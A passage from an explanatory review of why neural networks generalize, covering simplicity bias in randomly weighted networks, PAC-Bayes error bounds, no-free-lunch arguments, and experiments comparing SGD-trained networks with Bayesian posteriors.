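| More layers or larger weights, with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations | Large increase |
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | Very low complexity at any depth |
| Gating | Increase, even with ReLU |

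Layer normalization rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard mean and spread. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the nonlinear steps. Gating multiplies signals together. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so larger weights mostly scale the function up without adding oscillations. With tanh, larger weights make each neuron switch more abruptly, and further layers compound the effect.

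Virtually all of the random ReLU networks had low complexity. But Teney and colleagues also built a network whose output is a sum of waves, with a random strength for each frequency, and its functions looked like white noise. They conclude that networks have no inherent simplicity bias, and that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization probably became popular because researchers collectively searched for designs that suit real data. On this view, Claim A holds for most networks in use partly because researchers abandoned designs for which it didn't.

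Two studies report different but compatible effects of depth. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled networks with up to eight hidden layers and found that complex functions became more common up to two layers, as the networks could express more functions, and less common after that. Teney and colleagues found almost no effect of depth in ReLU networks, but their frequency measure leaves out the constant part of a function. A deeper ReLU network can get closer to a constant function while its remaining variation keeps the same average frequency.

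### Transformers with random weights

Language models use transformers, which combine many of these components, including layer normalization, residual connections and a form of multiplication called attention. Teney and colleagues tested the 2019 language model GPT-2 with 12 transformer blocks and random weights. They gave it one random token (a word or piece of a word), had it produce 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token, and measured the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the result. They averaged this complexity over 1,000 sequences, with new weights for each.

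The sequences were relatively simple, as Goldblum and colleagues had reported in 2023. Replacing the standard activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Larger signals inside the network also increased complexity, and greater depth magnified these differences. Small networks show a similar pattern, which suggests that transformers get their bias from the same components.

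However, the experiment measures something narrower than the prior over functions. A language model's function maps every possible context to a prediction, but each run followed only one path through those contexts. Always choosing the most probable token can also easily produce a loop, and a looping sequence has very low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Teney and colleagues suggest that the bias could explain why language models tend to repeat themselves.

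These measurements date from 2018 to 2024, and researchers have not yet settled on a way to measure simplicity in large networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, say that a broadly applicable measure "remains elusive". They propose measuring a trained network's simplicity by fitting polynomials to its outputs along straight lines between pairs of data points and averaging the polynomials' degrees. This average tracked generalization less well when they used noise instead of real images as the endpoints. Experiments that use all 128 binary inputs, or an even grid, may likewise miss what matters for real data.

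### How much of the bias is a preference for constant answers?

A preference for lopsided functions, which output mostly 0s or mostly 1s, could by itself produce most of the striking results from the seven-input network. Suppose a prior picks the number of 1s uniformly from 0 to 128, then picks uniformly among the functions with that number. Each constant function gets a probability of 1/129, while each function with 64 ones gets about 3 × 10^(−40), which is 37 orders of magnitude less. Probability would also fall as Lempel–Ziv complexity rises, because lopsided strings compress well. So neither the wide range of probabilities nor their correlation with complexity shows that the network's prior favours any other kind of simplicity.

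This matters because the imaginary prior would be useless for learning. It doesn't depend on which inputs get which answers, so after conditioning on the training data, every unseen input would have the same probability of being a 1. On a test set with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, functions drawn from the posterior would be right half the time on average. To explain generalization on balanced data, the prior of real networks must also assign different probabilities to functions with the same number of 1s.

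There is good evidence that randomly weighted networks favor simple functions even when lopsided outputs are ruled out. The perceptron with inputs of −1 and 1 can't favor one output over the other, yet Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that its prior was clearly biased, and that the bias correlated with Lempel–Ziv complexity. Yang and Salman's erf networks without thresholds have the same symmetry. With two layers and smaller weights, most of their variance came from components of degree 1, the simplest ones available. The wave-frequency results for ReLU networks also support this, because that measure excludes the constant part of the function.

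The size of this further bias is harder to establish. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues worked out one case exactly, for a perceptron with five inputs of 0 or 1 and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The perceptron copies a particular input if that input's weight is positive, the other four are negative, and the positive weight is larger in magnitude than the other four combined. This has a probability of 1/32 × 1/120, or 1 in 3,840. The perceptron can compute 370 functions that output 1 for exactly half of the 32 input combinations, and their average probability is 1 in 11,840. Copying a particular input is thus about three times as probable as the average for these functions. With normally distributed weights, the ratio was about ten.

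Those ratios are far smaller than 39 orders of magnitude, but a perceptron can compute only fairly simple functions, so the comparison excludes complicated ones. A network with hidden layers can compute much more complicated functions, so a bias towards simplicity can have a larger effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained such a network, with two layers of 20 neurons, on target functions that output 1 for exactly half of the inputs. The test error still rose with the complexity of the target. Because the experiment involved training, it can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the optimizer, but a preference for functions that give mostly the same output can't explain the result.

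Mingard, Skalse and colleagues cite evidence that batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's signal across a batch of examples, makes ReLU networks less likely to compute a constant function. They suggest this could be one reason the technique improves generalization on data with balanced classes.

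## From a bias towards simple functions to low test error

Randomly weighted networks favour simple functions, but this helps them predict only on some problems. Suppose the network with seven binary inputs trains on 64 of the 128 input combinations and is tested on the other 64. Every target function has a counterpart that agrees with it on the 64 training inputs and gives the opposite answer on the rest. Both targets produce the same training set, so a learner that gets 90% of the unseen inputs right for one target gets 10% right for its counterpart. Averaged over all 2^128 targets, every learner therefore has a test error of exactly 50%. Wolpert and Schaffer proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s.

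A learner that does well on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on some others. The shortfall on each can be tiny, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. It is easier to see on parity, whose answer changes whenever a single input bit is flipped. A network that tends to give similar inputs the same answer will often be wrong on parity, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that trained networks could do worse than chance on it.

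### A bound on the error

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory to put a number on how well a prior suits a problem. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For interpolating classifiers with two classes, the theorem gives

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

- **ε** is the expected error: the probability that a function drawn from the Bayesian posterior gets a new example wrong.
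- **m** is the number of training examples, which must come independently from the same source as the new ones.
- **U** is the set of functions that get all m training examples right.
- **P(U)** is the prior probability of that set, or the chance that randomly drawn weights fit the training data. It is the same quantity as P(S) in Bayes' rule.
- **δ** is the risk of an unrepresentative training set. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
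- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

If m = 10,000, ln(1/P(U)) = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, then ln(2m/δ) is ln(2,000,000), or about 14.5, and the right-hand side is 1,014.5/9,999, or about 0.1015. So ε is at most 1 − e^(−0.1015), or about 9.6%.

In this example, the chance that random weights fit the data is e^(−1,000), or about 10^(−434). This is tiny, but far larger than it would be under a prior that gave every labelling equal probability. The chance would then be 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010), and the bound would be just over 50%, which is useless.

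The bound holds because a function with a high error is very unlikely to fit a large training set. A function with an error of 11% gets 10,000 independent examples right with probability 0.89^10,000, or about e^(−1,165). If every function in the prior had an error of at least 11%, the functions that fit the training set would hold, on average, at most about e^(−1,165) of the prior probability. If the functions that fit actually hold e^(−1,000), nearly all of that probability must belong to functions with errors below 11%.

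The bound contains neither the number of weights nor any measure of simplicity, so simplicity matters only through P(U). If the target function has a prior probability of 2^(−K), then P(U) is at least that large, because the target always fits its own training data. In the example, a prior probability of 2^(−1,443) for the target would be enough. So if the prior gives a function of complexity K a probability of roughly 2^(−K), a target is simple enough when its complexity in bits is well below the number of training examples. This condition on the prior doesn't hold for every function, because some simple functions have very little volume.

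### How well the bound tracked measured error

Valle Pérez and colleagues used 10,000 training images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and merged each dataset's ten classes into two groups of five. They trained networks with SGD until every training image was classified correctly, then averaged the test error over eight random starts. They estimated P(U) from the NNGP, the infinitely wide version of the network.

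| Data | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds ranked the three datasets correctly by error. They also rose with the measured error as Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones. But they were 10 to 18 percentage points above the measured error, and for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 the bound was higher than the error rate of random guessing.

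The comparison is also mismatched, because the theorem concerns functions drawn from the posterior, while the measured errors come from SGD. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume Claim B, that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the weights that fit the data. The results are compatible with this assumption but test it only weakly. On MNIST, the convolutional network could have had any error from zero to 13.4% without exceeding the bound, so SGD's error could be several times lower or higher than the posterior's without this table showing it.

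The bounds also depend on how widely the random weights are spread. With a narrower spread for the fully connected network, the bound for MNIST was higher than the one for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong order. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the spread after SGD training and found it about ten times smaller than they had assumed. With the measured value, every bound was above 50%. They caution that this may not be the right value to use, but acknowledge that SGD might favour better solutions than volume alone would predict.

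In a follow-up, *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) note that most PAC-Bayes bounds for deep learning use distributions over weights, whereas theirs uses a distribution over functions. They consider this a key reason their bound works so well. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) is more sceptical about such bounds in general. It accepts that a higher P(U), also known as the marginal likelihood, can give a stronger guarantee, but reports only limited connections between the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep learning and actual generalization. A larger P(U) lowers the upper bound on the error, but the error itself can be anywhere below that bound.

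### Ordered and chaotic networks

A better test is to change the prior and measure how the error changes. Earlier studies couldn't do this, because the bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the spread of the weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), the final version of the 2023 study, avoids this problem by using tanh networks.

The behaviour of a deep network with this S-shaped activation function depends on σ_w, the scale of the random weights:

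- **Ordered regime (small σ_w).** Each layer makes the signals from any two inputs more alike. In a very deep network, all inputs end up with nearly the same signal, and so with the same answer.
- **Chaotic regime (large σ_w).** Large weights make each neuron act like a switch, so a small difference between two inputs can send it to opposite extremes. Each layer pushes similar inputs further apart.

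In the 2023 version, Mingard, Rees and colleagues worked out the extreme case of an infinitely wide network whose depth and σ_w both grow without limit. The network's outputs for different inputs become independent, with both labels equally likely. Every function is then equally probable, so the prior has no bias.

The main experiment used networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh neurons, with σ_w between 1 and 8, and measured the prior by drawing 100 million random settings of the weights. At σ_w = 1, the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias towards simple functions was weaker, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

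The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which can offset even a bias of 10^25 towards simple functions. Let P(K) be the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1.

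Now suppose the probability of each function falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K). A function that is 100 bits simpler than another is still 2^90, or about 10^27, times as probable. But there are 2^100 times as many functions at the higher complexity, so together they are about 1,000 times as probable as the simpler ones. The same problem occurred at σ_w = 8, where complex functions had most of the total probability.

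### What happened to the error

Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest, repeating this from 1,000 random starts for each target. They used a variant of SGD that focuses on examples the network has recently misclassified, and stopped training once the network classified all 64 training inputs correctly.

On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias had much higher test error than the network with σ_w = 1. It usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the network with σ_w = 1 most often learned a simpler one. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex ones. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

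They also discarded every function above a complexity limit, this time with 100 training inputs. For the unbiased learner, raising the limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the error. For the network with σ_w = 1 it made little difference, because that network hardly ever found the more complex functions. In 10,000 samples it found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, while the network with σ_w = 8 found none below about 70.

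Test error also rose with σ_w and with the number of layers in fully connected tanh networks trained with ordinary SGD on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Giving a quarter or half of the MNIST training images wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of a stronger bias towards simple functions.

This is good evidence that SGD can't make up for a poor prior in these networks. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the prior's effect, because σ_w also sets the starting weights. When tanh neurons start on the flat parts of their curve, they pass back very little gradient, which could change where training ends. So the higher error might come from the training process rather than the prior.

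### Predicting what training finds

The best reply to this worry is that Mingard, Rees and colleagues could predict roughly what SGD would find without using any information about SGD. If a function gets a share ε of all inputs wrong, the chance that it fits m random training examples is about (1 − ε)^m. This is its average likelihood. Multiplying it by the prior gives

P(K | m examples) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m,

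where the left-hand side is the probability of ending with a function of complexity K, and ε_K is the error of the best functions with that complexity. In practice, they averaged the likelihood over the five functions with the lowest errors.

The likelihood depends on the data, while the prior depends on the network. With 64 training examples, a function that gets 10% of inputs wrong has a likelihood of about 1 in 850, and one that gets 25% wrong has a likelihood of about 1 in 100 million. More examples therefore concentrate the likelihood around the complexity of the target. But a few scattered mistakes can turn a simple function into a complex one without adding much error. With a flat P(K), the likelihood can suppress these complex functions. With a prior like the one at σ_w = 8, they have so much prior probability that it takes many training examples to outweigh it.

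They compared these predictions with the complexities of the functions found in 1,000 training runs, for three targets and several training set sizes. The predictions captured the main trends for both values of σ_w. Using one function or fifty at each complexity, instead of five, made little difference. Since the calculation leaves out gradient descent, this agreement makes the prior a much more likely explanation for the higher error than some side effect of large starting weights.

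Still, the test is coarse, because two functions can have the same complexity and very different test errors. SGD could match the predicted complexities while preferring functions with lower or higher test error at each level of complexity. The image networks are also too large for the likelihood to be calculated, so the argument for them relies on their resemblance to the small system.

The paper makes fairly modest claims for the prior. It leaves open the possibility that SGD adds useful biases of its own, and even suggests that much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimizer introduces. That concedes more to the optimizer than the phrase "second-order effect" implies.

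### Why should simplicity be the right bias?

This shows that a prior works well when it suits the target, but not why real targets should suit a prior that favours simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of deep learning tend to leave out this step.

Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish the simplicity of a class of functions from the simplicity of the functions in it. The guarantees of classical learning theory depend on a simple class, meaning an inflexible one, so a class of 100 irregular functions comes with the same guarantee as a class of 100 tidy ones. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual functions, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem. They also note that the length of a description depends on the language, so a function can be simple in one language and complex in another. They conclude that the name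 "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

The PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data, so it doesn't show that a bias towards simple functions in particular leads to low test error. A prior could give half its probability to one particular patternless function. If that function is the target, P(U) is at least one half, and with 10,000 examples the bound on the error is about 0.15%, even though the prior favours a complex function. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about a related family of PAC-Bayes bounds, which are tight only when the prior suits the problem.

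This objection is right about simplicity, but it is less of a problem for the bound. We can estimate P(U) from the training data, so we don't have to assume it is large. If it is large enough, functions drawn from the posterior will probably generalize to new examples from the same source, regardless of why P(U) is large. This doesn't explain why P(U) is so much larger for real labels than for random ones. The answer depends partly on the world, so an argument about networks alone can't provide it.

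One answer is that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt this as a general claim, and inferring it from the success of machine learning would be circular if the aim is to explain that success. They also consider whether people make data simple by how they collect and organize it, and whether narrower claims might hold for some kinds of data, such as photographs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2023, when they wrote that the past success of Occam's razor doesn't explain why it works.

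### The reply that real data are compressible

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible datasets, nearly all of which are random noise that no program could compress. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue on empirical grounds that real datasets are very different from this noise and share enough structure for one broad preference for simplicity to work on many of them.

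Goldblum and colleagues measured this by using trained networks as compressors. Listing the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. If a classifier gives every correct label a probability of one half, a suitable code needs only one bit per image, or 50,000 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. For CIFAR-10 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, they compressed the labels to well below the size of a plain list. They also proved that if the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

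This shows that real labels are not typical of all possible labels, which hardly anyone doubted. But any classifier that beats guessing can be used to compress the labels once there are enough of them. So saying that the labels are compressible is close to saying that networks can learn them, which is what we are trying to explain.

In a second, more informative experiment, convolutional networks were trained on tabular data for tasks such as predicting airline delays. Each row was turned into a small image with one pixel for each feature. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but the rearranged tables have no such structure. The networks still performed well, and a bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance. So whatever bias these networks have is useful for more than photographs.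 The experiment can't show whether that bias comes from the prior or from training, because all the networks were trained.

### When a preference for simplicity hurts

A network can do well on a task without having the best bias for it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for better biases by optimizing the activation function. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that activation function to improve the network's performance on held-out data.

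For image classification, the learned activation functions improved very little on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant that is already popular. On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset.

Their most telling comparison used the same images for two tasks. In one, the network chose among ten classes, and in the other it output the number of the class, such as the value of a handwritten digit. The learned functions gave a clear benefit only in the second task, where more complex solutions were also more accurate. Since the images and correct answers were the same in both tasks, how well a preference for simplicity works depends on how people pose the problem as well as on the world. This favours the narrower claims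 that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe over any general principle that simple functions are right.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a rule is

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained),

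where N is the number of training examples. As a made-up example, suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The crude rule is cheaper up to 3,000 examples, and the better one is cheaper after that. The formula has the same form as the product of prior and likelihood: if a function has a prior probability of 2^(−K), taking logarithms turns the product into K bits plus a cost for each example.

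Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that networks had to sort into small and large. The digit's shape determined the label, apart from some noise, but its colour was also correlated with the label. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In another version, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did but took many examples to learn. The networks used shape first and switched to the watermarks later, which would hurt them on new images where the watermarks no longer matched the labels. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

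This weakens the philosophical objection a little. A learner of this kind can do well even if the world isn't simple, because with enough data it will drop a simple rule that predicts badly. But its preference for simplicity can still hurt its predictions when data are scarce, and more data can hurt them when conditions change. The simplicity bias in these experiments is also a property of training rather than of the prior. Marty and colleagues estimated the complexity of each rule from how many examples a trained network needed to learn it, so their measure of simplicity includes whatever the optimizer contributes.

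## Comparing trained networks with the Bayesian posterior, function by function

The evidence so far only loosely tests Claim B, that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. In the final version of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability that SGD finds a given function and compared it with that function's posterior probability. Louis, a co-author, still separates this hypothesis from the one about simple priors in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (2025).

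For tasks with two classes, such as odd and even digits, they counted how often training produced each labelling of 50 or 100 test examples. The test set has to be tiny because doubling its size roughly squares the number of runs needed. If the most common labelling of 100 images turns up once in 100 runs, the most common labelling of 200 similar images will turn up about once in 10,000 runs.

### The posterior of an infinitely wide network

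Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior using the NNGP, the infinitely wide version of the network, because its posterior has a formula. They couldn't estimate it by sampling random weights and counting the resulting functions, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 training images.

The last layer of a network adds up the signals of the M neurons before it, each multiplied by a random weight:

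f(x) = (1/√M) Σ_j w_j φ_j(x),

where φ_j(x) is the signal of neuron j for the image x. A sum of many independent random terms is close to normally distributed. As M grows, the outputs for any set of images approach a joint normal distribution, in which the covariance of the outputs for images x and x′ is a fixed number K(x, x′). This number, the kernel, depends on the architecture and the spread of the weights. It is large when the network tends to treat the two images alike.

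Once we know the correct outputs for the training images, standard formulas give the distribution of the output for a new image x:

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = K(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here y is the vector of training labels, each −1 or 1, K contains the kernel values for every pair of training images, k contains the kernel values between x and each training image, and I is the identity matrix. The small number σ², which Mingard and colleagues set to 0.002, lets the outputs differ slightly from the labels.

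Suppose we train on one image with label 1, ignore σ², and set the kernel of each image with itself to 1. If the kernel between the training image and a new image is 0.8, the new output has mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The output is positive with probability 91%, so the new image will probably get the same label. With a kernel of 0.2, the probability falls to 58%.

Sampling a function from this posterior means drawing the outputs for all the test images jointly and labeling an image 1 if its output is positive. This doesn't require training a network or drawing its weights.

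The formulas hold for squared-error loss, which penalizes the squared distance between output and label. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which penalizes giving the correct class a low probability. For experiments with cross-entropy, Mingard and colleagues required only that the outputs have the right signs, which makes the posterior non-normal, with no simple formula. They used expectation propagation (EP), which approximates this posterior with a normal distribution, to estimate P(f) and P(S). The posterior probability of f is then P(f)/P(S).

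EP tends to underestimate these probabilities, so the researchers multiplied its estimates by a constant to make them sum to 1. The constant was 3.59 for a fully connected network on MNIST, but about 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. This scaling can hide a disagreement about the overall size of the probabilities, although it can't create a correlation. The researchers also applied EP only to functions the optimizer had already found, so they could easily have missed functions with high posterior probability that it didn't find. The experiments with squared error are therefore better evidence.

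### Odd and even digits

For the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 MNIST images, using squared error. They ran SGD from a million random starts and drew a million functions from the NNGP posterior.

The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each sample. Their probabilities under SGD and the posterior typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10^(−30).

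This is impressive agreement on a logarithmic scale. On the scale of test error, SGD still made about 17% more mistakes than the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues also used EP to estimate the posterior probability of functions with 0 to 100 errors. The logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose. Over half of all possible labellings have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 has three or fewer, so accurate functions can hold most of the posterior probability only if each is vastly more probable than a typical labelling. Mingard and colleagues conjectured that SGD's probabilities follow the same line, but they could not test this because functions with many errors never appear in a million runs.

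### How much is there to agree about?

Most of the agreement on 913 functions may come from a few hard images rather than from 913 separate successes. Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability of misclassifying each test image and found that it varied by many orders of magnitude. Multiplying these single-image probabilities accurately predicted the probabilities of whole functions for both SGD and the NNGP, so errors on different images were nearly independent.

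If ten images could be classified either way and the other 90 were reliably classified correctly, those ten would produce 2^10 = 1,024 functions. So a close match between SGD and the posterior on hundreds of functions may reflect only similar error rates on a dozen or so ambiguous digits. Very different learners might all find a 4 that looks like a 9 hard to classify. Comparing SGD with the posterior of a different architecture would help test this. If the match were nearly as close, the agreement would have more to do with the digits than with the prior.

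Their experiment with the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps, partly answers this worry. The NTK's mean error was 1.69%, between those of the NNGP and SGD, but it missed many of the functions that the other two found. The functions it found accounted for only 77.5% of the posterior's probability and 65.8% of SGD's, and it strongly favoured one function with two errors. So methods with similar test errors don't necessarily find the same functions. SGD was closer to the posterior, which involves no training, than to this idealized form of gradient descent.

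Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small steps were the cause but had not established this. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) explains that the NTK and the NNGP use the same features when only the last layer learns. In the infinitely wide limit, the difference between them therefore comes from training the earlier layers.

### Other networks and other data

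The other experiments gave less uniform results. The table includes only those that used squared error and for which Mingard and colleagues reported the overlap in both directions. Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each weight.

| Task and optimizer | Error: trained | Error: posterior | Shared functions' part of trained probability | Shared functions' part of posterior probability |
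|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Radar signals, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST, 20% of labels random, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The radar task has only 301 training examples, each with 34 measurements of signals from the ionosphere. Nearly everything Adam found was also in the posterior sample, but more than half of the posterior's probability belonged to functions that Adam didn't find. Adam seems to have concentrated on a smaller set of functions, and its mean error was a little lower.

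Mingard and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, on 45,000 film reviews from IMDb and tested it on 50. Training was so slow that they had only 2,200 trained networks to compare with 26,000 draws from the posterior. With samples this small, many functions would appear in only one sample even if the two distributions were identical, so the modest overlap is weak evidence about whether they match.

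They also trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST with Adam and cross-entropy loss. The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly, though they matched less closely than on MNIST. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of the image, cut the mean error from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability of the most accurate function found, in both the posterior and the trained networks. This supports the architecture explanation, because the NNGP showed the same improvement without any training.

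In a repeat of the max-pooling experiment with squared error, the same function made up more than 99% of the results from both SGD and the NNGP. The two agree almost perfectly, but all other functions together made up less than 1% of the results from each, which left very little to compare.

Agreement was worse with less data. With 1,000 MNIST training images instead of 10,000, the functions in the NNGP sample accounted for only about 40% of the probability for networks trained with Adagrad, another variant of SGD. As the training set grew, the correlation strengthened and the error fell. The weaker match on small training sets is awkward for the claim that SGD is a Bayesian sampler, because the learner's inductive bias matters most when there is little data and many functions remain plausible.

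### When some of the labels are random

SGD and the Bayesian posterior disagreed most clearly when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the MNIST training labels and tested on 50 images. SGD found functions that held 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of its runs ended on functions that appeared in the posterior sample.

The mean errors also diverged. With the original labels and a test set of the same size, the mean error was 2.64% for SGD and 3.22% for the NNGP. With the random labels, SGD's error rose about fivefold, to 13.4%, while the NNGP's less than doubled, to 5.80%. Rare functions that appear in only one sample by chance can lower the overlap, but they can't explain a gap this large in the mean errors.

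Mingard and colleagues attribute the failure to a weaker bias. They argue informally that functions with vastly more volume should also attract vastly more starting points. Random labels shrink the differences in posterior probability between accurate and inaccurate functions, so other influences on the optimizer can have more effect. This explanation is plausible, but the posterior they sampled was still concentrated enough to have a low error.

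Some of the gap could also come from the two methods solving slightly different problems. SGD trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the false ones. The NNGP formula allows some noise in the outputs, so its posterior can leave a false label unfitted if fitting it would require a very improbable function.

Claim B clearly fails in this experiment, at least with the NNGP standing in for the posterior. The posterior generalized better than the trained networks, so SGD wasn't making up for a poor prior. The experiment shows that a good posterior doesn't guarantee a good trained network, and that the optimizer can more than double the error.

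### Limits of the comparison

The biggest gap in the argument is that it compares finite trained networks with the posterior of an infinitely wide one. Earlier work had shown that the NNGP approximates the prior of finite networks well, but the posterior is harder to approximate. A network with random parameters is extraordinarily unlikely to fit thousands of labels, and a normal approximation that is accurate for typical draws can be badly wrong for such rare ones. The kernel also stays fixed in the infinite limit, whereas a finite network can adapt its internal features to the labels.

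One test by Mingard and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained the small network with seven binary inputs on 32 of the 128 possible input combinations and compared SGD with the exact posterior, which they sampled by guess-and-check with ten billion random draws. The two sets of probabilities were correlated and similar in size, but with cross-entropy loss, SGD gave the most likely functions about twice their posterior probability.

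A factor of two is small compared with the full range of probabilities, but Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that it can change the average error significantly when one function dominates. They also had to choose target functions that random networks compute fairly often, because otherwise too few draws would have fitted the training data. EP did poorly on the more complex of these targets. For the most complex ones, samples from EP never produced the same function twice.

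The image tasks were also easy. Telling odd digits from even ones with an error below 2% is much easier than sorting photographs into a thousand classes, and Mingard and colleagues say that the optimizer's bias may matter more on tasks with larger errors. Even on MNIST, with the prior held fixed, the mean error ranged from about 1% to 2.7% depending on the optimizer and batch size.

These runs normally stopped after the first pass through the training data without errors. Practitioners often train much longer, but this difference seems to matter less. When Mingard and colleagues trained for another 64 passes, Adam's test error fell from 2.20% to 1.73%, and its probabilities of finding particular functions generally moved closer to the posterior.

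Finally, a million runs can't measure the probability of events much rarer than one in a million. A function with a posterior probability of 10^(−20) could have a probability of 10^(−9) under SGD without the experiment detecting the difference. This hardly matters for the average error on MNIST, because the shared functions hold nearly all of SGD's probability, but it matters for inferring how often training produces a rare, badly behaved function.

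### Sampling the posterior of finite networks

Other researchers have sampled the posterior of larger finite networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC takes random steps through weight space and, over a long enough run, spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

The posterior in this work differs a little from P_B(f|S). It gives weights θ a density proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T), where U is the total cross-entropy loss on the training set plus a penalty for weights that are unlikely under the prior. Weights that misclassify a few training examples keep some probability. The temperature T is 1 for the true posterior, and lowering it concentrates probability on weights with low U. Researchers also usually average the predictions of many sampled networks, which tends to improve accuracy by itself.

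In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that this posterior predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. They tested a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and a network with an LSTM layer on film reviews. Temperatures well below 1 improved the predictions, and for ResNet-20 the averaged networks beat SGD even at T = 0.0001. This "cold posterior" effect is a problem for the architecture explanation because it suggests that SGD finds better functions than sampling from the true posterior does.

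Wenzel and colleagues partly blamed the prior. When they drew random weights for ResNet-20, each network put most images into just a few classes, which they considered a poor starting assumption. This behaviour looks much like the preference for lopsided functions in randomly weighted ReLU networks, which others had seen as a helpful bias towards simplicity.

They also asked whether SGD's advantage came from its starting point. They trained a network with SGD, switched to MCMC for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back. SGD recovered its original accuracy, so the sampling hadn't destroyed whatever made SGD work. But the sampler might not have moved far from the solution where it started, which would weaken this evidence.

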